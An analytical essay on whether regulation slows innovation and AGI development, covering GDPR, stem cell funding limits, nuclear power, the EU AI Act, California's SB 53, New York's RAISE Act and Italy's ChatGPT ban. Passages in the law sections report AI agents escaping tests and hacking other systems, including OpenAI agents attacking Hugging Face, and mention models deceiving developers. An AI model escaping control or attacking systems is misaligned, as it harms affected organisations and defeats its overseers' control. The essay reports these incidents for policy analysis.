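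The rules reduced the number of minor patents but not the number of radical inventions, perhaps because a firm with a very valuable idea will accept the extra duties. This may not hold for other rules. Aghion and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that laws against dismissing workers reduced radical inventions but not minor ones, and another which found that such laws increased innovation.

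A leading AI laboratory is far above any threshold of this kind. The nearest equivalent in AI is a law that applies only above a certain amount of training compute. A developer just below that amount might keep its next model under the threshold and improve its algorithms instead of using more compute. French firms seem to have responded similarly, since the rules shifted their patents towards labour-saving technology.

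### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison, because it restricts how software companies use one of their inputs, personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and must let people see and delete the data held about them. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

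In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019 to study GDPR's effect on start-ups. After GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the American number, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The relative fall was about 31% for businesses that depended heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The fall was largest in the first six months.

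These figures could overstate the damage to innovation worldwide. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals a month, and GDPR causes investors to move ten of them from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 and America 110, so Europe is 18% behind, although the total hasn't changed. Some deals probably did move this way. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after GDPR and shifted towards ventures closer to home.

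The most dramatic estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and reduced the arrival of new ones by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps weren't all bad ones. This makes sense if developers can't predict which apps will succeed.

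Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. Google announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and then began its store's first major removal of old apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from the store on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps from its store, which lost only about a tenth of its apps after GDPR and had been shrinking at a similar rate before.

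This is a serious problem for the estimate, but some of the effect was real. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not cover developers who had left the business. Europe probably did lose some useful apps because of GDPR, but far fewer than a third of those in the store.

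Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, explains why GDPR's effects are hard to measure. The law covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, and some companies changed their practices worldwide, so few firms are unaffected enough to serve as a comparison. Comparing against firms that the law also affected would make the measured effect too small, while investment moving from Europe to America would make it too large. Johnson concludes that most studies find harm to firms, but that the evidence on innovation is more mixed.

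### Why compliance costs favour large firms

Johnson also reports that GDPR hurt smaller firms more, and that the market for supplying data services to websites became more concentrated. A likely reason is that part of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a law requires every firm to spend $1 million on legal advice and new software, that is 10% of a $10 million budget but only 0.01% of a $10 billion one.

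Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that 90% of small American banks reported higher compliance costs after the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Many of them stopped offering some kinds of mortgage or credit.

Fixed compliance costs are a legitimate worry for start-ups, but they give little reason to expect a delay to AGI, because the laboratories closest to building it are among the firms best able to pay. A rule could still delay AGI if it forced a small company to close that would have found an important new method, but nobody can know how often that happens.

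### Stem cells and the limits on federal money

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed. They could still create new lines with private or state money, but had to keep that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

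In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited 16 early stem cell papers. They used RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, as a comparison because it became a major research field at about the same time and the policy didn't affect it. Comparing American and foreign papers in both fields let them separate the policy's effect from America's declining share of science in general.

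In 2002 and 2003, American output was 59% lower than the comparison predicted. From 2004 to 2007 it was 29% lower on average, and by 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The top 25 universities recovered almost completely, helped by private donors. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million in donations by 2006. Other American institutions recovered only partly. Scientists also avoided some of the restrictions by working with colleagues abroad.

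*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted publications instead of citations and found no significant overall effect. American scientists contributed to 34% of the world's papers on these cells up to 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two results are compatible because scientists published only 42 of the 1,847 papers in the first five years after isolating the cells, so an early slump hardly affects the total.

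The policy did reduce the creation of new cell lines, the work it targeted most directly, but this accounted for less than a tenth of the papers. Vakili and colleagues credit the states, which provided $250 million in 2007 alone, with filling part of the gap. Furman and colleagues point out that the recovery began before much of the state money arrived, so private funding and foreign partners must have mattered too.

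Countries with broader restrictions did much worse. Germany, Japan and eight others that constrained the research by law or custom produced 28% of papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Part of this gap may come from the attitudes behind the restrictions, since scientists in those countries might have avoided the subject anyway, but it is also harder for scientists to get around a ban than to replace a missing grant.

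### Can regulation speed innovation up?

In 1995 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovate, and that the gains can exceed the cost of compliance. This idea, now called the Porter hypothesis, applies best to rules that are strict about results and flexible about methods. A limit on a car's emissions lets engineers redesign the engine or build an electric car, but a law requiring a particular filter gives them no reason to look for anything better.

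Porter and van der Linde argued that firms may need a law to make them do something profitable, because managers have limited time and information. Pollution is often wasted material, and a rule can make a company notice waste it had overlooked. A rule also applies to competitors, so a firm that invests in cleaner methods is less likely to lose business to one that doesn't.

The hypothesis contains two claims that people often confuse. The weaker is that rules cause some innovation, and the stronger is that firms end up better off than they would have been without the rules. The weaker claim has much better support. Abiri cites a 2017 review which concluded that environmental rules can lead to cleaner technology and generally have only small effects on competitiveness. The review is evidence against the fear that rules will ruin an industry, but it doesn't show that rules make an industry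 more competitive.

Abiri says an analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation", but in a footnote he describes the finding as higher productivity, which is not the same as innovation. Even if the rules did increase innovation, overall progress might not be faster. For example, if a carmaker moves 100 engineers from gearboxes to batteries, its batteries improve faster but its gearboxes improve more slowly.

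Abiri, a law professor, wants to refute the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Apart from environmental rules, his main examples are:

- **Financial sandboxes.** Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision. This reduced the time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.
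- **Drug approval.** After reforms that began in 1992, the median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9.
- **Data standards.** IBM reported that adopting common standards for recording where data came from cut the time needed to clear outside data for use in AI by 58%.

The first two show that an efficient regulator causes less delay than a slow one. They don't compare regulation with no regulation, and the firms that passed through the sandbox may have been more promising to begin with. IBM's figure is about the company's own governance programme, so it is weak evidence about legal requirements. Abiri also presents as evidence about AI a survey in which investors asked for clear rules, but the survey was about digital assets.

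His more modest conclusion, that "how we regulate matters far more than whether we regulate", is easier to defend. He accepts that badly designed rules can do harm, and the examples show that deadlines, clear standards and enough staff can greatly affect how long approval takes.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus goes further and argues that regulation could bring AGI closer. In *How China might crush the West in the race to AGI*, written before GPT-5 came out, he assumes that making language models larger won't be enough to reach AGI. He says these models invent facts, and that companies have had too little commercial reason to try a different approach. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules of reasoning. China's censorship laws require chatbots to follow the party line, so he thinks Chinese companies might have to develop such systems to control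 what their models say, and might overtake the West as a result. Marcus wants Western governments to create a similar incentive for a better purpose, by setting high standards of truthfulness and penalising companies whose models defame people.

This is the Porter hypothesis applied to AGI, and it could work. If reliability is the last thing missing from AGI, a rule that moves researchers onto reliability could make AGI arrive sooner, even if it slows other work. But this depends on companies meeting the standard by solving the underlying problem. They might find it cheaper to add filters or make a model refuse questions about living people, which would satisfy the law without advancing research. Marcus was right that GPT-5 would not be AGI, at least by the definition on which it scored 57%. But Chinese companies have not overtaken American ones, so censorship has not yet had the effect he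 feared.

His argument should also concern people who support regulation because they want more time to prepare for AGI. If a truthfulness standard worked as he hopes, it would make AI more reliable and shorten that time.

### Nuclear power in the United States

The histories of three other technologies show what can happen over longer periods than most of these studies cover. These cases are famous partly because their restrictions were unusual, so they can't show how often regulation stops a technology.

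American nuclear regulation restricts a product, since a company needs federal permission to build and operate a reactor. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, and after 1978 they ordered none for about three decades. The next reactors that companies both started and finished building, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024.

Existing technology continued to spread during much of that time. Companies finished dozens of reactors that were already under construction and learned to run them for more of the year, so nuclear plants produced about three times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1980. But construction of new plants slowed, which gave companies fewer chances to improve designs by building them repeatedly.

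Regulation was only part of the cause. Safety requirements changed while plants were under construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and builders had to redo expensive work. But orders had collapsed before the accident, as electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected and borrowing became more expensive. France also regulated reactor safety, but built most of its reactors in the 1970s and 1980s by repeating a few standard designs. Research and construction also continued in Japan, South Korea and later China, which in 2021 connected a new type of gas-cooled reactor to its grid.

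### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, publicly asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals.

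The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research directly restricted experiments, but only some types. It was voluntary, and scientists generally complied. It lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced it with safety precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into detailed guidelines in 1976 and started to relax them within a few years.

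The guidelines slowed some work for longer than the moratorium had. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to travel to a British military laboratory to find a secure enough facility. The American company Genentech avoided the problem by building the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and succeeded the same year. The United States approved the resulting drug in 1982, eight years after Berg's letter. The guidelines do not appear to have delayed biotechnology for long.

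### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU requires approval before anyone can sell a genetically modified crop or plant it commercially. It approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004 because several governments refused to support them. Only one genetically modified crop has since become established on European farms, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain. In 2015 the EU also allowed its members to ban crops it had approved, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory.

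The slowdown in growing genetically modified crops in Europe has lasted for more than 25 years. Although the rule applied to products, it also affected research, because companies had little reason to develop seeds that European farmers couldn't plant. Field trials declined steeply, and in 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it was moving its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. University scientists in Europe kept working on plant genetics, and commercial development continued in the Americas and Asia. By 2019, farmers worldwide were growing modified crops on about 190 million hectares. Europe imports large amounts of modified soy for animal feed.

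The biologists' moratorium applied directly to research but slowed it little, while the European rules applied to products and drove much of the commercial research away. Whether a rule applies directly to research therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it slows that research. The length of the restriction and the size of the market it closes may matter more. A ban on planting a type of maize closes nearly the whole market for its seed wherever the ban applies, whereas a ban on a few uses of AI would leave most of a model's market open.

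### What carries over to AI

Delay is especially expensive for nuclear power. If a utility has borrowed $6 billion at 8% interest, each year of delay costs it $480 million in interest, and the unfinished reactor has no other use. An AI laboratory can keep using its chips while a model waits for release. Data centres and chip factories are more like reactors, because they are expensive, fixed in place and worth little until they are finished. Experience with nuclear power is therefore a better guide to the effects of rules on AI's inputs than to the effects of reviewing finished models.

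The French and GDPR studies covered many firms, most of them small. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each can afford lawyers and evaluators. Estimates from those studies therefore probably overstate how much compliance costs would slow frontier development, though they may be about right for AI start-ups. Having few developers also makes a voluntary pause easier to organise. In 1974 relatively few laboratories could join DNA, and public funders paid for most of their work. But AI companies have investors and are competing for much larger potential profits, so a letter from a few respected scientists would be less likely to stop them.

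Stem cell scientists could escape the limits on federal funding by finding another funder or a foreign partner. Leading AI laboratories rely mainly on private money, so a similar limit on government grants would hardly affect them. GDPR is harder to escape, because a company that leaves Europe must still obey it when serving Europeans. A rule on AI training would be harder to escape than the funding limits but easier than GDPR. Researchers can work remotely and companies can rent computers abroad, but the largest data centres take years to build.

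**Speed of change.** American stem cell research took about six years to recover, a short time in medicine. Six years ago, the best language model was GPT-3. If AGI is only a few years away, a slump that would be temporary in other fields could last for all the remaining time. AI companies might adapt faster than universities, which had to find donors and build separate laboratories. But regulators would have less time to correct their mistakes than the National Institutes of Health had, which could take a few years to relax its DNA guidelines without doing much harm.

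AI laboratories also use each model to help build the next, whereas a utility can design a new reactor without running its last one. These industries therefore offer little guidance on rules that keep laboratories from using their own models.

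## What the AI laws in force have done so far

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly require developers to assess risks, write down what they find, and show the result to the public or a regulator. None of them requires a laboratory to get official approval before using its own models. That limits how much these laws could have slowed research, but some of the duties begin before a model goes on sale.

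### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes every frontier model, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on a model the information they need, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

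The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, but it still has to obey the Act.

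The European Commission couldn't enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

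A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations. This duty can arise before training starts, because developers usually plan a run's compute in advance. But the developer doesn't need permission or a reply to start training.

### The research exemption

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. This exemption matters for AGI because a laboratory may use an unreleased model for months to help build the next one.

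Lawyers disagree about how far the exemption goes. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some think it exempts tests in which AI agents escaped and hacked other systems. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying a system out for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A laboratory test from which an agent accidentally escapes doesn't fit that definition well.

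However, the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main pretraining run. This requirement is easiest to reconcile with the exemption when a company goes on to sell the model, since the company can't properly assess the model's risks if it starts on release day. The Act is much harder to apply to a model that never leaves the company. If the courts read the exemption broadly, a laboratory could do most of the work leading to AGI without being subject to these duties.

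### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the state as choosing disclosure over restrictions on what models can do. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

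Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report on each new model, but they can do so on the day they release it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the system cards companies already publish with their models can satisfy this duty, so the report needn't delay a release.

The part of SB 53 most able to slow research is the framework that developers write themselves. It must explain how a developer reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. If a developer promises in its framework to keep a dangerous model from its own researchers until certain safeguards are ready, SB 53 makes that promise binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer in a hurry could rewrite the promise, provided it publishes the new framework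 and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so only companies' preparations for it could have had any effect so far. It closely follows SB 53, but gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days. They must also file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this statement gives contact details and names the company's owners, and the state can ask for more. The filing requirement is technically a rule on development, but it would hardly delay a training run.

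| Law | Before or during training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission if a model will pass 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, subject to the disputed research exemption | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Transparency report by release day |
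| RAISE (from January 2027) | File a disclosure statement; publish and follow a safety framework | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Transparency report by release day |

Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, with some additional requirements (KPMG, 2026). In November 2026, California announced further steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such rules might slow research more than SB 53, depending on whether a model has to meet the standards before a company can use it.

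### The hack that SB 53 didn't cover

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, which is also what Amodei wanted disclosure to do.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports on the first big test of that law, SB 53. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state said that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. This is because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a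 test designed to provoke it.

SB 53 therefore exempts many near misses from reporting, though near misses are the failures most useful as warnings. People learned of the one at OpenAI anyway. A lower reporting threshold would have given officials a right to the details and required only a few hours of paperwork from OpenAI, so the higher threshold did little to speed up research.

### Late launches in Europe

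Europeans have often had to wait for AI products. Companies usually blamed laws other than the AI Act:

- **Google's Bard** reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its launch in the United States and Britain. Ireland's data protection regulator had said that Google hadn't given it enough information about privacy.
- **Meta** said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main concern was whether data protection law let it train on Europeans' posts.
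- **Apple Intelligence** came to iPhones in the EU in March 2025, five months after the United States. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products.
- **OpenAI's video generator Sora** arrived in February 2025, nearly three months late. Britain had to wait just as long, although it has no equivalent of the AI Act.

All four happened before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, five days after the duties began. The launch shows that a company could meet the duties without delaying a release, though one case can't show that they never cause delays.

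Companies' explanations are also weak evidence, because a company may delay a release because it is short of chips, or to put pressure on lawmakers, and then blame regulation. But the regulator's intervention over Bard is on the public record, so regulation caused at least some of the delay to European releases.

These delays probably had almost no effect on research. Suppose a company makes 20% of its sales in Europe, and a new product would raise sales by 10%. Launching it there three months late would cost the company 0.5% of a year's revenue. Even if the company cut its compute by 0.5% for the whole of Gan's 18-month period, his formula would give a delay of less than a day. Meta's dispute could have mattered more, because it concerned training data. In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. It resumed them about a year later, and during the pause it could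 still train on all its other data.

### Compliance costs and investment

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In 2021 the Commission estimated that complying would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 system, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. That year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, put the total cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment in Europe would fall by almost a fifth.

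Nobody can yet test these predictions, because the Act's high-risk duties haven't begun. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment passed that summer postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. These duties are the part of the Act that matters most to European hospitals, banks and employers, some of which have probably spent money preparing for them.

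Good figures for frontier developers' compliance costs don't seem to exist, but even a generous guess is small compared with their budgets. A company that employed 50 people to comply with all these laws, at $500,000 each, would spend $25 million a year. Anthropic's compute commitments, spread over ten years, would come to about $80 billion a year, so the compliance team would cost 0.03% as much. If Anthropic took that money from research compute, Gan's formula would give a delay of two or three hours. This estimate leaves out the time of senior researchers, which is harder to replace.

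The same team would be a much heavier burden for a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue, because it would cost 5% of that revenue. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. For a company that could afford only one such run a year, compliance would add 18% to the cost of the run.

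CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI out of concern that they would discourage development. The evidence on investment can't settle whether that concern is right. Careful studies have examined GDPR and venture capital, but no study yet seems to isolate the effect of the AI Act or SB 53.

Simple comparisons of investment between countries don't help much in judging the effect of AI regulation. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $4.5 billion into British ones. Yet Britain hadn't adopted the EU's AI Act, and Ritchie and colleagues describe British governments from 2021 as deliberately taking a more permissive "pro-innovation" approach. Something other than AI regulation must explain most of the gap between Britain and America, and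 the same causes could explain much of the gap between the EU and America.

Britain is a weak comparison for the EU, even though the two had the same technology laws until recently. British companies must follow the AI Act when they sell models in the EU, and Google DeepMind, the most important AI laboratory in Britain, belongs to an American company. State laws in America raise the same problem. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would leave no unregulated group for economists to study.

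### Trends before and after each law

METR's time horizons allow a rough comparison of progress before and after August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. In METR's original estimates, the horizon was just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI had developed before the duties applied. At that rate, the horizon was doubling about every four months. It then doubled in a little over three months, reaching 4 hours 49 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

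Progress therefore didn't slow visibly, but the comparison is very imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The horizon would have shrunk since GPT-5 if the true value were at the bottom of that range, and would have been doubling about every five weeks if it were at the top.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026, just after SB 53 took effect. Nobody thinks the law caused this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that measures of capability did not accelerate as much, so estimates of progress after SB 53 would depend on which measure was used.

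The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, and Kinniment and colleagues had warned by November that the relevant capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's internal models give some recent evidence. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the company's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Research inside the company therefore continued after the Commission gained its powers, whether or not releases were affected.

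An unbroken trend doesn't prove that a law had no effect. Suppose the time horizon would have doubled every four months, but a law made research 5% slower, so the time horizon doubled every 4.2 months instead. After a year, it would be 7.2 times as long as at the start rather than 8 times. METR's estimates for individual models are far too uncertain to detect that difference of about 9%. But if AGI were otherwise ten years away, a 5% slowdown would delay it by about six months.

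Other factors can also hide a law's effect. AI began to speed up AI research in the same period, and that gain might have been larger without the laws. Companies may have adapted before the laws took effect, since by early 2024 they knew roughly what the AI Act would require. Some effects would come years later, because laboratories order chips and plan data centres years ahead.

The trends are better at ruling out large effects than small ones. If the laws had halved the pace of research, then on METR's central estimates that pace would have more than doubled in late 2025 without them. An effect that large is possible, but it would be surprising from laws that mostly require documents. What the laws require is better evidence than the trends that any delay so far has been small.

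### Models below the compute threshold

Compute thresholds are meant to cover only the most powerful models. Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 operations raised doubts about whether the American laws do this. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, also said that most had used less than 10^26, and that many had used far less. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

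That clarification matters because SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original training run. If Anthropic had left those out, a model could have seemed to fall below the threshold when it didn't. Given the clarification, most of the Claude models released in 2026 appear not to be "frontier models" under SB 53 or under RAISE, which uses the same threshold.

SB 53 counts the computation used to train a model together with the computation used to train any earlier model the developer built it on. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 5 × 10^25 to improve it. Neither step reaches the law's threshold of 10^26, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the improved model. Anthropic's figures may already include such earlier training, but its brief public statements don't make this clear.

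Anthropic would still be a "frontier developer" if it had trained even one model above the threshold, and its strongest models may well be above it. It would then need a safety framework, but only for those models. For models below the threshold, SB 53 wouldn't require a transparency report, summaries of risks from internal use or reports of critical safety incidents, though it encourages developers to report incidents. Anthropic publishes much of this information voluntarily, but a less cooperative company could legally disclose nothing about an equally capable model.

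The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be at half of California's threshold but five times the EU's. Kaplan's disclosure therefore doesn't show that the Claude models are exempt from the AI Act's heavier duties, although the many that used "considerably less" than 10^26 could be closer to the EU threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. The American laws give regulators no such power, so a model just below their threshold is exempt however dangerous it is.

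Critics had already raised this problem with SB 1047, a stricter California bill that also relied on compute and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts the objection that such a threshold could miss smaller models that gained worrying capabilities through more efficient training. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), RAISE originally covered only models whose training compute had also cost more than $100 million. This second test would have made the problem worse, because models could have escaped it more easily each year as chips got cheaper.

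The gap could grow quickly. A commenter replying to backslashN guessed that Fable 5.0 had used 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since then give about three times as much capability from the same compute. If so, a laboratory could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations. SB 53 wouldn't cover that model, because the law applies only above 10^26. The commenter's earlier estimates for other Claude models had been several times too high, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a model is covered.

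There is no evidence that Anthropic kept models below SB 53's compute threshold to avoid the law, whereas French firms do seem to stay at 49 employees to avoid rules that apply from 50. Anthropic supported SB 53 and already published most of what it requires, and using less compute saves money with or without the law. A stricter law with the same threshold would give companies more reason to stay below it.

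By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify whether it does. A test based on capability would keep up with the most advanced models better, but a developer can't know a model's capabilities before training it. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to vote on any change.

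## Two cases of models taken off the market

The laws described so far mostly require documents. Governments also have older powers, and two governments have used them to take leading AI models off the market. In 2023, Italy's data protection regulator issued an order that closed ChatGPT there for four weeks. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to suspend two Claude models three days after their launch. Both orders applied almost immediately, so researchers know when any effects should have begun. This is much harder to determine for the AI Act because companies saw it coming for years.

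### Italy's order on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, received a report of a data breach involving ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. Ten days later, it issued an urgent order under GDPR that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's four complaints: OpenAI didn't tell people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about people, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking Italian users.

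The complaint about training data could have affected research, because OpenAI might have had to retrain its models if the Garante had made it remove all Italians' personal data from them. Instead, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* lists nine measures, none of which required OpenAI to retrain a model or stop training a new one. The Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI completed seven of them by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it trained on personal data, let people object to this, and let them correct or delete false information about themselves. It also had to ask users' ages and stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. The other two measures, an information campaign and a plan for stricter age checks, could wait until May.

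ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI made its changes across Europe, including a form that lets users keep their chats out of its training data. The Garante had said it didn't want to hamper AI's development (Fortune, 2023), and its terms were consistent with that. OpenAI's research probably lost little more than some training data because of them. The lost income was small too. If Italians had supplied 3% of OpenAI's revenue, four weeks without them would have cost it about 0.2% of a year's total.

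The legal dispute lasted much longer than the closure. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. PPC Land reported that the court based its judgment almost entirely on a procedural point, so other companies can probably learn little from it about when they may train on personal data.

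### What happened to Italian programmers

Because only Italy lost ChatGPT, economists could compare the change in Italian output with the change in countries that kept it. Let $I_0$ and $I_1$ be average output in Italy before and during the ban, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ the same averages in the comparison countries. The estimated effect of the ban is

$$(I_1 - I_0) - (C_1 - C_0).$$

The subtraction matters because Easter fell nine days after the closure, and people work less around Easter. If Italian programmers went from 100 changes a week to 85 while French programmers went from 100 to 90, the estimated effect would be a loss of 5 changes a week, not 15.

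The best data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported within weeks that Italian programmers' output had fallen by about half for two working days and then recovered. The figure covers only releases of finished software by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On average, each of these programmers published a release on 2.4% of days. Their total activity on GitHub did not fall significantly.

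Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after. They found no significant overall effect on whether a programmer produced anything on a given day. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something during the first two working days of the ban, and then the effect shrank. One possible reason is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced users resolved somewhat fewer reported problems than before.

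In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Italians' contributions fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. The average Italian user made about six contributions a week, so each lost roughly one contribution every two or three weeks. Contributions from the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2%, while those from more experienced users showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although the evidence for that is weaker.

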